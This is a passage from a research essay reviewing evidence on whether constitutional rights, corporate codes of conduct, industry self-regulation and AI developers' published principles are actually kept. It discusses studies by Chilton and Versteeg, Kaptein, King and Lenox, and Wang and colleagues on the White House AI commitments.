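The book covers eight rights in 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights*, a 2018 companion essay by Chilton and Versteeg, adds gender equality and lists the measure used for each right in practice. Most of the measures are ratings from CIRI, the dataset that Law and Versteeg used for their compliance scores.

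| Right | Constitutions with it, 1946 | Constitutions with it, 2010 | Measure of practice | Better practice where promised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unionizing | 27% | 77% | CIRI rating | Yes |
| Forming political parties | 8% | 65% | CIRI rating | Yes |
| Religion | 81% | 95% | CIRI rating | Yes |
| Expression | 87% | 97% | CIRI rating | No |
| Movement | 47% | 89% | CIRI rating | No |
| Freedom from torture | 41% | 85% | Human Rights Score | No |
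| Education | 66% | 82% | Education spending, share of GDP | No |
| Healthcare | 25% | 71% | Health spending, share of GDP | No |
| Gender equality | 8% | 46% | Index of life expectancy, schooling, seats in parliament and other gaps | No |

Some of the negative results are more informative than others. By 2010 only about six countries lacked a free speech clause, so there was little to compare the others with. Freedom of religion has the same problem, which makes its good result less secure than the results for unions and parties. The findings on torture, movement and healthcare are stronger evidence. The share of constitutions with a clause on torture or movement roughly doubled, and the share with one on healthcare nearly tripled, so many more countries can be observed both with and without these clauses.

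Spending is also only a rough measure of whether a government keeps a promise of health or education. A government that trained more nurses during an economic boom could be keeping its promise even if health spending fell as a share of GDP.

Chilton and Versteeg ran the same set of comparisons for every right. As Linos points out in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, a 2021 review of the book, this left them little room to choose whichever method suited their theory. They compared countries that have a right with countries that don't, and then compared countries before and after adopting it. The most demanding comparison was a stacked event study, which works in three steps:

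1. For each adoption of a right, take the adopting country and a control group of countries whose constitutions didn't change in the same 11 years.
2. Line up all these small datasets so that the adoption is always in year zero.
3. Stack them, and estimate how much more practice changed in the adopting countries than in the control groups.

The control groups remove improvements that would have happened anyway, for example because foreign governments were pressing all countries to respect trade unions.

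### What an organisation adds

A government usually controls the police and the army, so it can ignore a right unless someone punishes it for doing so. In Chilton and Versteeg's theory, citizens do this through protests, votes, lawsuits and civil disobedience. This is hard because, as in Weingast's model, they must agree that the government has exceeded its limits, and each must expect enough others to join in.

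Linos notes that the book draws on research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, according to which governments have most reason to worry when at least 3.5% of the population joins a protest, or 350,000 people in a country of ten million. A union federation in that country with 500,000 members, each paying €5 a month, would have a membership list, local branches that can tell each member that the others are coming, and €30 million a year, some of which could pay for lawyers. Far more people may want to travel freely around the country, but they have no membership list, branches or dues.

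People join unions, parties and churches mainly for reasons such as better wages, political influence or worship, so these groups already exist when a government attacks the right they depend on. A group that campaigns for free speech or against torture has to recruit people who care about the cause itself, and most of the benefits of its work go to people who never join. Linos contrasts the regular contact and material benefits of union membership with the thank-you note and address labels that a donor to an advocacy group might get.

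The law helps established organisations too. A group with legal personality can open a bank account, sign a lease and sue in its own name, so its members don't have to take on these risks personally. It can also survive a change of leaders. A constitutional right to unionize protects the union itself, whereas a free speech clause gives no special status to a group that campaigns for free speech.

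The case studies follow unions in Tunisia, parties in Myanmar and religious groups in Russia. The Russian groups went to court, lobbied sympathetic lawmakers, circulated petitions and ran education campaigns. In Poland, by contrast, protest groups that formed only after the government began to suppress dissent couldn't stop it.

Two survey experiments suggest why individual rights are harder to defend. Researchers told some people in Turkey that a ban on Wikipedia violated their constitution's free speech clause, and told some Americans that torturing terrorist suspects violated the Bill of Rights. This barely changed support for either measure. A government that violates such a right may therefore lose few supporters, even when people know it is acting unconstitutionally. But both experiments were about individual rights, so we can't tell whether people would have cared more about a ban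 on a union.

Even organised groups can usually only delay a determined government. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, and quote a remark attributed to Henry Kissinger, "The illegal we do immediately, the unconstitutional takes a little longer." They don't think the delay depends on democracy or independent courts. Many autocrats hold elections and use the constitution to strengthen their position, so an organisation that catches them breaking it can embarrass them.

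AI developers' promises differ in the same way. A promise to give notice before withdrawing a model benefits business customers, who have contracts, lawyers and trade associations. Job applicants benefit from a promise that hiring software will treat them fairly, but they don't know each other and may never learn that the software rejected them.

### How solid is the pattern?

The book's theory classes three of the eight rights as organizational, and only those three were associated with better practice. Three rights chosen at random would have a 1 in 56 chance of matching the theory's group. The match is reassuring only if the grouping didn't depend on the results.

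Linos questions whether rights can be sorted this way. Newspapers often defend free speech, schools campaign for education and hospitals for healthcare. Chilton and Versteeg answer that these bodies lack a large membership with the means and motivation to resist, and that the state can easily win them over. That is plausible, but if newspapers count as the organizations behind free speech, then free speech is an organizational right that fails the test. Linos also thinks the theory puts too much weight on material benefits. Religious movements, human rights campaigns and ethnonationalist groups can all hold people together by offering belonging and purpose.

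A more serious problem is selection. A union movement that is strong enough to get its rights into a constitution may be strong enough to defend them without one. The event study can't separate the effect of a new clause from the effect of a union movement that was growing when the country adopted it. Similarly, the Russian Orthodox Church didn't need to assert its rights for many years because it was too powerful for even Putin to challenge. Linos considers this a convincing example of an organizational right, but it may just show that governments leave powerful organizations alone, regardless of the constitution.

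Organisations also defend their own rights first. Freedom of religion was well defended in Russia, and the court set that right against Pussy Riot's protest. If an AI developer gave each of its principles an organised defender, the best-organised group might get its way at the expense of the others.

Linos treats the Covid-19 pandemic as a hard test of the theory. Early on, she saw signs that religious freedom and the right to unionize were holding up somewhat better than free movement and education. The signs were much weaker for political parties. The test is complicated because governments had good reason to restrict movement and close schools during a pandemic. Linos tries to separate necessary restrictions from power grabs, such as the Hungarian government's use of the emergency to limit transgender rights. Only the power grabs provide much evidence about whether organisations protect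 rights.

Dyevre (2023), in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, calls the book's evidence the strongest and most comprehensive so far, but wants replications before anyone treats the findings as settled. The main results come from observation rather than a randomised experiment. The book covers eight rights and leaves out many others, including property, equal treatment and a fair trial. Dyevre also finds it hard to see how the Polish and Colombian case studies relate to the main argument.

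*Beyond Constitutional Rights* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2023), a reply to a symposium on their book, calls for better data on rights and new methods. It also discusses how judges' interpretations can change what a written right means. The book mainly counts written rights, but Chilton and Versteeg checked them against a survey of 200 constitutional experts in 100 countries, which also asked about rights that come from court decisions.

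### Do courts make the difference?

Many lawyers would have expected courts, not unions, to make rights effective. Donors have acted on that belief, and the World Bank alone spent $2.9 billion on rule-of-law reforms from 1990 to the mid-2000s. In their 2018 essay, Chilton and Versteeg tested whether constitutional rights work better in countries with strong courts. They counted a country's courts as strong if CIRI gave its judges the top rating for independence and the courts had the power of judicial review, meaning they could strike down unconstitutional laws.

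The test uses a regression of roughly this form:

practice = *a* + *b* × right + *c* × court + *d* × (right × court) + controls

"Right" is 1 if the constitution contains the right, "court" is 1 if the country has a strong court, and each is otherwise 0. The important number is *d*, which measures how much more the written right raises the score in a country with a strong court than in one without. Suppose a country with neither scores 1.0, one with only the right scores 1.1, and one with only the court scores 1.5. If a country with both scores 1.6, then *d* is zero, because the right adds 0.1 with or without the court.

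In the preferred models, *d* wasn't positive and significant for any of the nine rights, and it was significantly negative for freedom of movement. A few alternative models gave positive results for religion, torture or speech, but these disappeared when the specification changed.

Countries with independent courts do respect rights more overall, and several other studies have found the same. In the example above, the court had five times the effect of the written right. But we lack evidence that courts make governments keep the particular promises in their constitutions.

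Earlier studies that tested this more directly mostly agree, though none made it their main question. Frank Cross compared 53 countries and found that independent courts didn't improve the enforcement of constitutional protections against unreasonable searches. Such courts seemed to matter more in countries without those protections. Charles Crabtree and Michael Nelson found that independent courts reduced the effect of some constitutional rights and didn't significantly change the effect of others. James Melton, however, found that constitutional freedoms of expression, association and movement did improve practice in authoritarian countries with very independent judges, but few such countries exist.

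The test also has a weak comparison group, because few countries have a strong court but lack the right in question. Those that do, such as Australia, which has no bill of rights, may be unusual. Their good records make a written right look unnecessary where courts are strong, but those records may owe more to a long democratic history. Dyevre adds that the study used matching, which pairs similar countries and relies on what he calls "heroic assumptions" about having measured every relevant difference. A null result from such data doesn't rule out a real benefit.

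Still, there are good reasons to expect courts to struggle against governments. Courts depend on the executive to carry out their rulings, and a government that dislikes those rulings can attack the courts. After Poland's 2015 election, the new government refused to swear in judges its predecessor had appointed, changed the constitutional court's quorum rules, and declined to publish the rulings against it. Russia's first constitutional court lasted two years before a conflict with President Yeltsin led to its closure. Judges who foresee such attacks may avoid difficult cases or rule in line with majority opinion.

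Chilton and Versteeg point out that the state has to enforce constitutional law against itself, whereas it enforces ordinary law against private parties. An AI company is a private party, and it can't pack the court or refuse to publish its judgments. The weak results for constitutional courts are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if people could sue a developer over a broken promise.

### Who uses a right to sue?

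The study of courts compares countries rather than rights, so it doesn't show whether a right to healthcare works better when patients can enforce it in court than when the constitution presents it only as a goal. Testing that would require comparing both versions of the right in countries with similarly independent judges, and checking whether more people got treatment where patients could enforce it.

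Colombia comes closest to showing what strong enforcement of social rights can do, because its judges are unusually active. David Landau's study, which Chilton and Versteeg cite, found that court enforcement there tended to direct resources towards people with higher incomes, who could afford to sue, and did little for the poor. The courts did enforce the right, but access to them was unequal. A patient who wins a case may get an expensive drug, but if the health budget is fixed, the money has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a rural clinic whose patients never sue.

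Letting people sue over a right can therefore increase the number of individual promises kept without improving the overall level of protection. This fits Chilton and Versteeg's finding that rights to education and healthcare aren't associated with higher spending, since lawsuits could redistribute a budget without enlarging it. But Landau studied one country, and lawsuits over medical treatment are a special case because each successful claim uses up money. By contrast, a ruling that makes a company stop using a biased algorithm could help every applicant, including those who would never have sued.

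### Enforcers that take complaints

People who can't afford a lawyer may still be able to complain to a public body. Nearly 120 countries have a national human rights institution, usually a commission or an ombudsman, which monitors how the government treats people. The United Nations has promoted these bodies since 1993 through a set of standards called the Paris Principles. *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (Linos and Pegram, 2017) examines what makes them effective.

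One study of human rights institutions combined a statistical comparison, using data on democracy, income, trade and armed conflict, with case studies that included Peru's ombudsman. Formal safeguards contributed greatly to the institutions' effectiveness, even in authoritarian countries and those in transition. The patterns were similar with a different cutoff between democracies and autocracies. A mandate to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build broad support.

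The finding on complaints fits well with the theory of organizational rights. Prisoners at risk of torture have no union, and most people who need protection from the police will never meet each other. An office that investigates their complaints gives them a permanent organization with staff, records and a reason to defend its role. If it also helps thousands of people with ordinary problems, such as unpaid pensions, it gains supporters who might object when the government tries to weaken it.

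There are two reasons for caution. Linos and Pegram assessed how effective the institutions were, but an ombudsman can be busy and respected without reducing police torture. Governments also choose what powers to grant, so those that set up strong institutions may already be more willing to listen to them. The results for authoritarian countries make this explanation less likely, because many governments modelled their institutions on the UN's standards. They don't rule it out, since governments could still decide how closely to follow those standards.

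A national human rights institution can also be independent only on paper. A network of these institutions reviews its members and gives the best an "A", which allows them to speak at the UN Human Rights Council. Qatar's institution kept its "A" in 2016, although the human rights group Alkarama objected that it wasn't independent of the executive. In Britain, cuts halved the staff of the Equality and Human Rights Commission around 2012. Lacatus and Carraro (2023), in *National human rights institutions*, argue that independence is essential but shouldn't be purely formal, and note that these institutions also need the government's cooperation to work well.

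Precise standards seem to help as well. Linos's review cites her work with Pegram on human rights institutions, which found that highly precise international templates were much more likely to influence national practice than flexible ones. She makes a similar point about constitutions by imagining a law that tells everyone to drive on whichever side of the road "maximizes safety". Such a law would do little to show who was at fault in a crash, and even an independent enforcer would have little basis for judging whether someone had broken a principle that vague.

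### What happens to leaders who break the rules?

Some constitutions say that the head of state or government can lose office for violating them. Gutmann and colleagues tested whether this provision, and each of three other features, goes with higher scores on their index of compliance with 14 rules. They controlled for how many of the 14 rules each constitution promises. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals based on their standard errors.

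| Feature of the constitution | How common | Difference in compliance index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders can be dismissed for violations | 25% | +0.47 | 0.16 to 0.77 |
| Office holders swear an oath to the constitution | 81% | +0.07 | −0.20 to 0.35 |
| Text names a foreign model | 2% | −0.97 | −2.00 to 0.07 |
| Text is twice as long, in words | n/a | −0.07 | −0.21 to 0.06 |

Only the dismissal clause has a statistically significant result. The difference is large, at nearly half a standard deviation, and fits the idea that leaders respond more to a threat of punishment than to a ceremony. It also fits the higher compliance that Lewkowicz and colleagues found where constitutions use more negative wording, though that evidence was weak. The contrast with oaths is less certain than it looks, because the two ranges overlap.

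The model includes fixed effects for countries and years, which remove lasting differences between countries and changes that affect the whole world. The estimate therefore comes from countries that gained or lost a dismissal clause. Many of them probably did so when they replaced their whole constitution, often during a transition to democracy, and the model doesn't control for democracy. This omission is serious because democracy and compliance correlate at 0.72. In the same team's later study of new constitutions, democratization was associated with a rise of 0.20 in the index. The estimate for this single clause is more than twice as large, which suggests that it includes the effects of other reforms. Gutmann and colleagues suggest re-examining the result with a better method for identifying causes.

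The same data offer a little evidence on list length. The number of core rules in a constitution correlates at 0.15 with the compliance index and at 0.11 with the version based on the share of promises kept. Gutmann and colleagues conclude that having many promises doesn't seem to harm compliance in itself. Up to 14 promises, a range that includes most AI lists, they found no sign that countries with more promises keep a smaller share of them. The index can't be used to test much longer lists.

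| Feature | Evidence for | Evidence against | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organised group depends on the right | All three organizational rights go with better practice, and none of the five individual rights do | Strong groups may win and defend their rights without help from the text, and the classification is open to dispute | Moderate |
| Independent court with judicial review | Countries with independent courts respect rights more in general | No robust sign that courts make written rights more effective, though few countries have a strong court and lack the right | Weak |
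| Individual lawsuits over social rights | Judges in Colombia actively enforce them | The benefits went mainly to people who could afford to sue | Weak, mostly from one country |
| Formal safeguards for an independent enforcer | They go with more effective institutions, even in authoritarian countries | Formal independence can be hollow, and an effective institution doesn't guarantee better practice | Moderate |
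| Power to handle complaints | It helps enforcers build broad support | Governments that grant this power may already be more willing to listen | Moderate |
| Dismissal of leaders for violations | Compliance is about half a standard deviation higher | The estimate doesn't account for transitions to democracy | Weak to moderate |
| Oath to uphold the constitution | The estimate is slightly positive | It isn't distinguishable from zero | Very weak |

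## Do company codes behave like constitutions?

The evidence on oaths, courts and complaints bodies comes from states, and a company that builds AI isn't much like a state. It can't imprison its critics, its customers can go elsewhere, and its managers can quickly rewrite its principles. No study seems to have directly compared how states and companies respond to longer lists of promises, but some of the differences between them clearly bear on dilution.

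### How a developer differs from a state

| Question | State with a constitution | AI developer with its own principles | Dilution among developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text? | Often an assembly, sometimes with a referendum | The managers who have to follow it | Less likely |
| Who can leave? | Few citizens | Customers and staff, but not everyone the AI affects | Less likely |
| Who can punish a breach? | Courts and voters, though the state has to enforce the rules against itself | Courts and regulators, but only where a law or contract applies | More likely if no law applies |
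| How easily can the text change? | Usually only by a special procedure | By a management decision | Less likely |
| Do rivals gain from restraint? | Rarely | Often | More likely |

A company that writes its own list can leave out whatever it doesn't intend to do, so it is less likely than a constitutional assembly to take on duties it can't fulfill. But it can also add principles that commit it to very little. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that a developer gives up nothing by signing a code that lacks clear, enforceable obligations, and can improve its reputation immediately. Such additions take no staff time away from older principles, but they could still lead readers to mistake firm promises for aspirations.

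A customer who objects to a broken promise can switch to a rival without waiting for others, and so avoids the coordination problem in Weingast's model. But switching protects only people who have a choice. A job applicant rejected by hiring software isn't the software company's customer and can't switch to a rival.

Dilution is less likely in a company's code than in a constitution because the code is easier to change. A government that finds a right inconvenient may need a competing right as an excuse, whereas a company can delete or suspend the principle. According to FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley*, the directors of the energy company Enron waived parts of its code of ethics before it collapsed, which allowed the chief financial officer to benefit. Deleting a broken promise also raises a company's compliance share, since the promise no longer counts. A researcher who read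 only the latest version of the company's principles would miss the deletion.

Competition is the strongest reason to expect more dilution among developers than among governments. A developer that delays a model for outside testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, a risk that a government doesn't face when it stops torturing prisoners. Suppose a reputation for responsibility is worth €10 million a year to a developer, and each principle costs €1 million a year to keep. Keeping five principles is profitable, but keeping 25 costs more than the reputation is worth.

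The company's best choice then depends on how the public judges partial compliance. If the company gains the reputation only by keeping every principle, it does best to abandon all 25, including the five it used to keep. If it gets some credit for each principle it keeps, it has no reason to drop those five.

A developer's restraint may also benefit its rivals. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves. A careful company therefore helps protect its competitors from public anger and new laws, even if they are not careful themselves. This weakens the incentive to follow even a short list of principles.

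### What research on business codes found

Most large companies have a code of conduct, and researchers have studied these codes for decades. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) defines a business code as a formal document, developed by and for a company, that guides the conduct of at least its managers and employees on multiple issues. A code that forbids staff to take bribes is in one way more like a criminal law than a constitution, because the people who issue it can punish those who break it. An AI developer's public principles include promises by the company itself, which its managers may break. Research on business codes is therefore more informative about whether engineers will follow a company's principles than about whether its executives will.

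Kaptein and Schwartz found 79 studies of whether codes work. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive.

The studies reached different results partly because they measured different things. Some treated a code as a set of specific rules and others as a statement of values. Some judged it by whether it reduced fraud and others by whether it improved the company's reputation. Kaptein and Schwartz also expect codes with more ambitious objectives to look less effective, since those objectives are harder to meet.

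Results also varied with the method. About 61% of the studies asked people what they thought happened in practice, and only four used fairly objective data such as legal actions or share prices. Questionnaires generally gave more favourable results, especially when they asked people to rate their own company's code. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with theirs. Studies of students were more negative, perhaps because many tested decisions made immediately after reading a code rather than its influence over years of work.

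One experiment suggests that a company's code may do little to counter a manager's orders. Participants imagined that a mistake by their boss had made a break-even project look very profitable, and that the boss had then told them to sign the false report and destroy the correct figures. The researchers told one group that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth, and told the other that the code didn't cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Kaptein and Schwartz argue that this doesn't show that codes don't work, only that the manager had more influence than the code.

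Selection is a problem here too. A company that expects legal trouble has an extra reason to write a code, so companies with codes may have worse records than those without, even if codes help. Comparing the same company before and after it adopts a code is better, but Kaptein and Schwartz knew of only three studies that tracked companies over time. In one, damage to corporate vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code. That result is encouraging, but it covers one airport over a short period, and enthusiasm for a new code can fade.

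### Having a code and enforcing it

A 2010 meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño combined the results of more than 30 years of research into unethical decisions at work. According to Mittelstadt's summary of the evidence, having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless companies built it into their culture and actively enforced it.

The result on enforcement is less secure than it sounds because, according to *Good apples in good barrels*, it rests on a limited number of studies. The article also reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. If so, enforcement may have the least effect on the employees most likely to break the rules.

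Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, surveyed 2,390 people at American organisations with more than 200 employees. They reported how often, in the past 12 months, they had seen or had first-hand knowledge of misconduct such as misleading customers or sexual harassment. Whether the organisation had a code explained only about 2% of the variation in their answers. Adding the code's content, how the organisation communicated it and how managers supported it to the model raised this to 32%.

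*From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009), an earlier version of the study, found that more memos, posters and newsletters about the code were not associated with less misconduct once the model included whether employees found the information accessible, clear and useful. The strongest factor was the conduct of local managers. Employees saw less misconduct where their managers set reasonable goals, were good role models, were approachable and responded properly to wrongdoing. For an AI developer, this suggests that how the head of an engineering team behaves may matter more than the chief executive's statement of principles.

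However, the managers' score may partly reflect the misconduct it is supposed to explain. An employee who has seen a supervisor cover up fraud probably won't describe that supervisor as a good role model. The score also measures good management in general, and only one of its six questions is about responding to improper conduct, so the study can't isolate the effect of punishment.

In the fuller models, having a code was associated with slightly more observed misconduct. The published article warns that codes can become counterproductive, but Kaptein also suggests two less worrying explanations. Companies may write codes because they already have a problem, and a code may help employees recognise misconduct they would otherwise have overlooked.

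### Has anyone measured the length of company codes?

Kaptein came close to measuring list length by asking employees which of 20 issues, such as conflicts of interest and environmental protection, their company's code addressed. This measures scope rather than length, because a code can make several promises on one issue. The average was about 13. Codes that covered more issues were associated with less misconduct, the opposite of what dilution predicts.

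The relationship shrinks as the model controls for more of the company's other practices. The table shows Kaptein's estimates as the difference in misconduct, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), associated with about five more issues (one standard deviation).

| What the model includes besides content | Difference in observed misconduct |
|---|---|
| Whether there is a code, and employees' characteristics | −0.19 |
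| The same, plus communication | −0.08 |
| The same, plus support from managers | −0.03 |

The last difference is tiny, so most of the apparent benefit of a broad code probably comes from the kind of company that writes one. A code's content had no significant relationship with misconduct in the quarter of cases where local managers supported the code least. A longer list of issues doesn't seem to reduce misconduct much unless managers act on it.

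Even the small remaining difference may come from the way Kaptein measured scope. The survey recorded what employees believed the code covered, and counted "unsure" as not covered. Even if two companies have identical codes, employees at the one with good training will know about more of the issues covered than employees at the one that never mentions its code. The survey could also have missed dilution, because it didn't measure whether compliance with older provisions fell when a company added new ones.

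Three other studies measured something related:

- **Issues and legal action.** Mathews's 1987 study of American manufacturing companies recorded how many of 64 possible issues their codes addressed, and compared the codes with civil actions by four federal agencies from 1973 to 1980. Neither having a code nor its content made a significant difference. Unlike Kaptein's survey, this used records of what regulators did, though regulators may find a company with a code easier to pursue.
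- **Values and share prices.** Donker, Poff and Zahir found in 2008 that Canadian companies whose codes mentioned more values had shares with a higher total market value relative to the book value of the company's assets. Investors' opinion of a company doesn't show whether it keeps its promises.
- **Word count and ratings.** A comparison of 347 large American companies, which Roddel (2023), in *Firms address corporate scandal with lengthy codes of ethics, study shows*, describes, found that the average code grew from 6,054 words in 2008 to 7,821 in 2019. For 271 of the companies, the researchers also examined changes in a rating of environmental, social and governance performance. The word count of a company's code didn't significantly predict whether its rating improved.

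Examples from the word-count study show that little can be inferred from a short code. By 2019, the manufacturer 3M had cut its code by more than 97%, to 444 words, and in 2020 it had the highest possible rating. Boeing's code was even shorter, at 344 words, but its rating fell by two grades between 2016 and 2020. Some of the shortest codes are short only because the details are elsewhere. The drug company Eli Lilly, for instance, moved its detailed rules into a separate handbook.

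*Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Erwin, 2011) found that companies with higher-quality codes ranked higher for corporate responsibility. This finding is about the quality of codes, not their length. A ranking that counts written policies will also favour companies with good codes, whether or not they follow those codes.

None of these studies counts the separate promises in a company's code and checks how many the company keeps, and no such study seems to exist. The evidence gives no sign that broader codes work worse, but it is too indirect to rule out dilution.

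### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer parallel to joint AI commitments, because its members are companies making promises about their own conduct. The trade association now called the American Chemistry Council started it in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Jennifer Nash compared environmental codes across trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. This resembles the finding that distrust leads to longer constitutions. It also means that a weak record among companies that sign a code may predate the code.

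For its first decade or so, Responsible Care had no outside certification and no penalties for poor performance. King and Lenox used it to test two predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Supporters of self-regulation expected pressure from other members to make companies improve, while critics expected some companies to join the programme for the reputation without carrying out its requirements. King and Lenox found that such opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful programme, and concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

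Later estimates were worse for the programme. Between 1988 and 2001, membership raised the pollution intensity of members' plants by an estimated 15.1%, after accounting for companies' choice of whether to join. Pollution across all plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so a member could truthfully report progress even if it would have done better outside the programme. Lenox attributed the industry's general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

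The industry replied that the criticism was out of date. Its representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification.

This change let researchers compare members with other chemical companies before and after the requirement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied the probability and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant average effect.

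These results are disappointing for anyone who hopes that outside audits will make voluntary AI commitments work. Certifying a management system may have little effect because it means checking procedures, and a plant can record its emissions well and still emit too much. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI developer has a process for testing models without checking whether the results ever delay a release. But an average near zero can hide improvements at some plants. The studies also don't show that fines or expulsion would fail, since certification is a weaker measure.

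The programme still exists. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits, and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for comparable companies outside the programme, we can't tell whether membership contributed to the cut. None of these studies compared members that had made many promises with members that had made few, so they don't show whether a shorter code would have worked better.

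### Why principles work better in medicine

Some professions do seem to follow their principles reasonably well. AI ethics has converged on a set of principles much like the four classic ones in medical ethics, and in 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission also proposed four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. If a short list were enough, these principles should work about as well in AI as in medicine. Mittelstadt gives four reasons to doubt that they will:

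- **Shared aims.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect.
- **Professional norms.** Medicine has built up an account of what makes a good doctor over centuries, often after scandals. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition.
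- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies that turn a principle such as avoiding harm into a decision about one patient. Developers have few tested ways of doing this, and most of the existing methods come from academic projects without commercial deadlines.
- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise. The main computing associations can only expel a member, who can go on working as before.

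Medical codes also suggest that a longer code isn't necessarily weaker. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, while the current one covers many practices and technologies in great detail. Mittelstadt considers the codes of the main computing associations comparatively short and too theoretical to guide behaviour. This comparison fits badly with the idea that brevity makes principles effective, though it doesn't prove that length helps, since doctors also risk losing their licences.

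The comparison arguably makes medicine look better than it was. Medicine had professional ethics for centuries before the abuses of research subjects that led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1978. Mittelstadt acknowledges that medical standards haven't entirely prevented negligence. AI may be at an earlier stage of the same process, and some of the gaps between the two fields could close. Mittelstadt wrote before governments had passed broad AI laws, so the point about legal accountability has probably dated more than the others.

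Another objection is that AI developers may not need to become a profession, because most of them are employees. A company can require its engineers, licensed or not, to run a safety test and dismiss those who skip it. Kaptein's findings on local managers suggest that this requirement could work if managers want the test done. Mittelstadt partly agrees, calling for a shift from the ethics of individual professionals to the ethics of their employers, but also for licensing developers of high-risk systems. A licence would matter most when managers tell engineers to skip the test, because an engineer who could lose it would have a personal reason to refuse.

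## Do AI developers keep the principles they sign, and does the number matter?

Engineers with no licence to lose can still consult a code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether doing so changes decisions. They used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, which had just revised it for the first time since 1992.

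In the study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers were asked to imagine starting work as lead developer at a new company. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. In each of 11 dilemmas, many adapted from questions that real developers had posted online, participants then chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

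The code of ethics made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to detect inspections and pollute less during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who hadn't were willing to write software that evades a test.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. With groups of about 50 people, the experiment would usually have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. It varied whether people saw a code, not how many principles the code contained.

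A side result that may be more useful is that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of the consequences of similar decisions may work better than a code of ethics. But the study didn't randomly assign students to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may simply be more careful people.

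No one seems to have replicated the experiment. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it, along with several other studies, as evidence that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. The paper adds that developers still lack tools for applying ethical principles in their work.

More recent evidence of which principles developers turn into working rules comes from the instructions they write for AI coding agents. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, searched 40,079 of these instruction files from 8,893 software projects and found 30 kinds of ethical consideration, written as concrete rules. But the rules mainly protect developers, maintainers and other project contributors, rather than the users and society that public AI principles aim to protect.

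### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

The most detailed evidence on companies concerns the White House commitments. Seven companies signed them in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done to meet them.

The commitments are too loosely worded to mark simply as kept or broken, so Wang and colleagues used the commitments' own words to divide the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses into whether the company offers bounties or prizes and whether its existing bounty programme covers its AI systems. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator.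 This meant 480 judgements, 30 for each company.

In the published version, Wang and colleagues report that companies earned an average of 52% of the 30 available points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

The lowest average score, 17%, was for the security of model weights, and eleven companies scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to market them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

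### What a score of 52% means

Wang and colleagues gave no point where they found no public evidence, so a score of 52% doesn't mean that companies broke 48% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. If companies had done 80% of what the indicators describe but publicly documented only 65% of that, they would score 52%. The problem is worst for the security of model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief.

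Other researchers have faced the same lack of information. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, was still emailing signatories such as Amazon to ask for statements on their progress.

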